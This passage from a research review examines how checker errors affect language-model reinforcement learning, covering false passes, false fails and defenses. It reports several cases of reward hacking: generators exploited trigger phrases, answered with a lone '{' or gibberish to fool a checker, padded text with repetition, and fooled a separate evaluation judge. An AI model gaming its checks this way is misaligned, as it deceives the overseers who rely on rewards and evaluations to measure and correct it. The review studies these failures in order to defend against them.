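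Judging by the table, the checker also seems to have become less useful during training. If it passed every supported summary, its false pass rate was about 50% for the original model and 88% for the model with the weaker penalty. These figures are rough, because people rated summaries of only 100 articles and applied a strict standard. But some increase is expected, since training removes the errors that the checker catches and leaves the ones it misses. Many of the remaining errors were added names, numbers or job titles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article.

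Later attempts to reward factual accuracy had similar side effects. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a generator rewarded for supported facts added less relevant ones, and its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, while the share of correct claims stayed 23 points above the original model's. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives examples in which a graded factuality score produced vague answers but a pass-or-fail reward preserved detail. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several of these rewards and found that they often favored length, format or brevity over accuracy. One reward ranked the original model's answers above those of the model trained on that reward.

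A better checker can't make up for incomplete criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that strong judges preferred a trained model's answers when applying the criteria used in training, but judges of the same class preferred the original model's answers when comparing overall quality without those criteria. The criteria omitted qualities such as relevance and conciseness.

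### False passes that a generator can learn to cause

In much current training, the generator writes several answers to one question, a checker passes or fails each, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable. If the checker fails good answers at rate β and passes bad ones at rate α, a good answer gets an average reward of 1 − β and a bad one gets α. Learning depends on the difference, 1 − α − β. Random errors shrink this difference but don't change its sign as long as α + β is below 1.

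Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random checker errors mostly slow a generator's learning. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

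Errors are much more dangerous when something the generator can write triggers them. Suppose half of all answers pass, and one answer in 100 contains a phrase that the checker always accepts. The phrase raises the pass rate by at most one point, so an ordinary test would barely detect it. But every answer with the phrase earns an above-average reward, so training makes the phrase more common, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*. Once every answer contains the phrase, they all pass and earn the same reward, so the rewards can no longer correct the problem.

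Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi describe, planted such errors in a checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the generator's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", the generator's accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The generator did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

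In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw a generator discover an error nobody had planted. They used a program to compare mathematical answers with the correct ones, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck the answers the program rejected. On ordinary tests, training this model on labelled verdicts raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

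The improved checker scored better but was worse for training. After about 450 steps, the generator's rewards jumped while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, declined. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. At its best, it averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a generator trained with the unimproved checker.

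Both of those checkers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues also tried a 3-billion-parameter checker that gave its verdict directly, and its rewards stayed within 0.4 points of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. Misleading openings fooled the trained reasoning checker 35% of the time and the direct one 0.2% of the time. This is encouraging for small classifiers, though the checker was given the correct answer and only had to compare short expressions.

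False passes don't always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on 250 programming tasks, once with ordinary tests and once with more thorough ones. The ordinary tests accepted some wrong programs, but the reward from these programs stayed flat. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2. The tests' faults differed from task to task, so there was probably no single trick for the model to learn. A stronger model might have found more of these faults.

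### False fails and missing rewards

A false fail gives a good answer the same reward as a bad one. If every good answer to a question fails, the generator learns nothing from that question. This is most likely on hard questions, where good answers are rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of questions but 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

The checking programs Huang and colleagues tested almost never passed a wrong mathematical answer, but they failed 14% of right ones on average, often because the format was unfamiliar. When an untrained model rechecked these rejections, the generator's average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. In general science, where the program failed 53% of right answers, rechecking raised accuracy by 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based checker matters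 more when answers are harder to verify.

False fails can change a generator's style as well as slow its progress. Gupta and Joshi describe a generator that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected English answers. Small entailment models tend to reject heavy paraphrases, so rewards from them may push a generator toward the source's wording. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, the share of summary words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, although the generator did not start copying long passages. Some of that rise is welcome, because invented details often introduce words that aren't in the article.

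Reducing false fails isn't enough if the checker then passes too many incorrect outputs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that checkers could recognize most correct programs and still provide poor rewards. In a controlled comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, two checkers had the same 1 − α − β of 0.3. Training reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% without errors. The difference is small because these errors were random. False passes that a generator can exploit can do far more damage.

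### Fresh labels, second checkers and retraining

Labels collected before training soon become outdated. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose α rose from 32% to 83% as the generators it checked became stronger. This suggests that developers should keep labelling the generator's current output, although the measurement did not come from a training run.

**Fresh human labels** have been used in this kind of training since at least 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly collected human comparisons of their generator's latest summaries and retrained the reward model on them, as Roit and colleagues explain. That work doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh labels. Egashira and colleagues came closer by replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step let a stalled generator eventually recover. To prevent a collapse, they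 had to use it at every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the trigger. At that rate, people supplying the verdicts would have to label half of the training data.

Choosing carefully which examples to label may reduce the number of labels needed. In another experiment in the survey, researchers rewarded a generator for matching its own majority answer. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

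A second checker that isn't used in training can show that the first has stopped working. Huang and colleagues detected the jump in false passes by having GPT-4o judge each saved version of the generator on its answers to 1,000 training questions. A developer can then stop training or return to an earlier version. This works only if the second checker has different weaknesses from the first. Gupta and Joshi describe generators that were trained on the verdicts of reasoning judges and also learned to fool the separate judge meant to evaluate them.

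**Retraining the checker** on its mistakes has worked in a narrow test. Li and colleagues, also in the survey, fine-tuned a judge on short strings it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false passes during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers would probably have to repeat the retraining as the generator changes.

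Adding a second reward to discourage one form of reward hacking can introduce another. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a generator that satisfied constraints at the expense of useful answers. The researchers tried a bonus for text to which the original model assigned a high probability. The generator then produced long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

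Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defense against exploitable false passes during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. There is therefore little evidence that these defenses would protect a small faithfulness checker.
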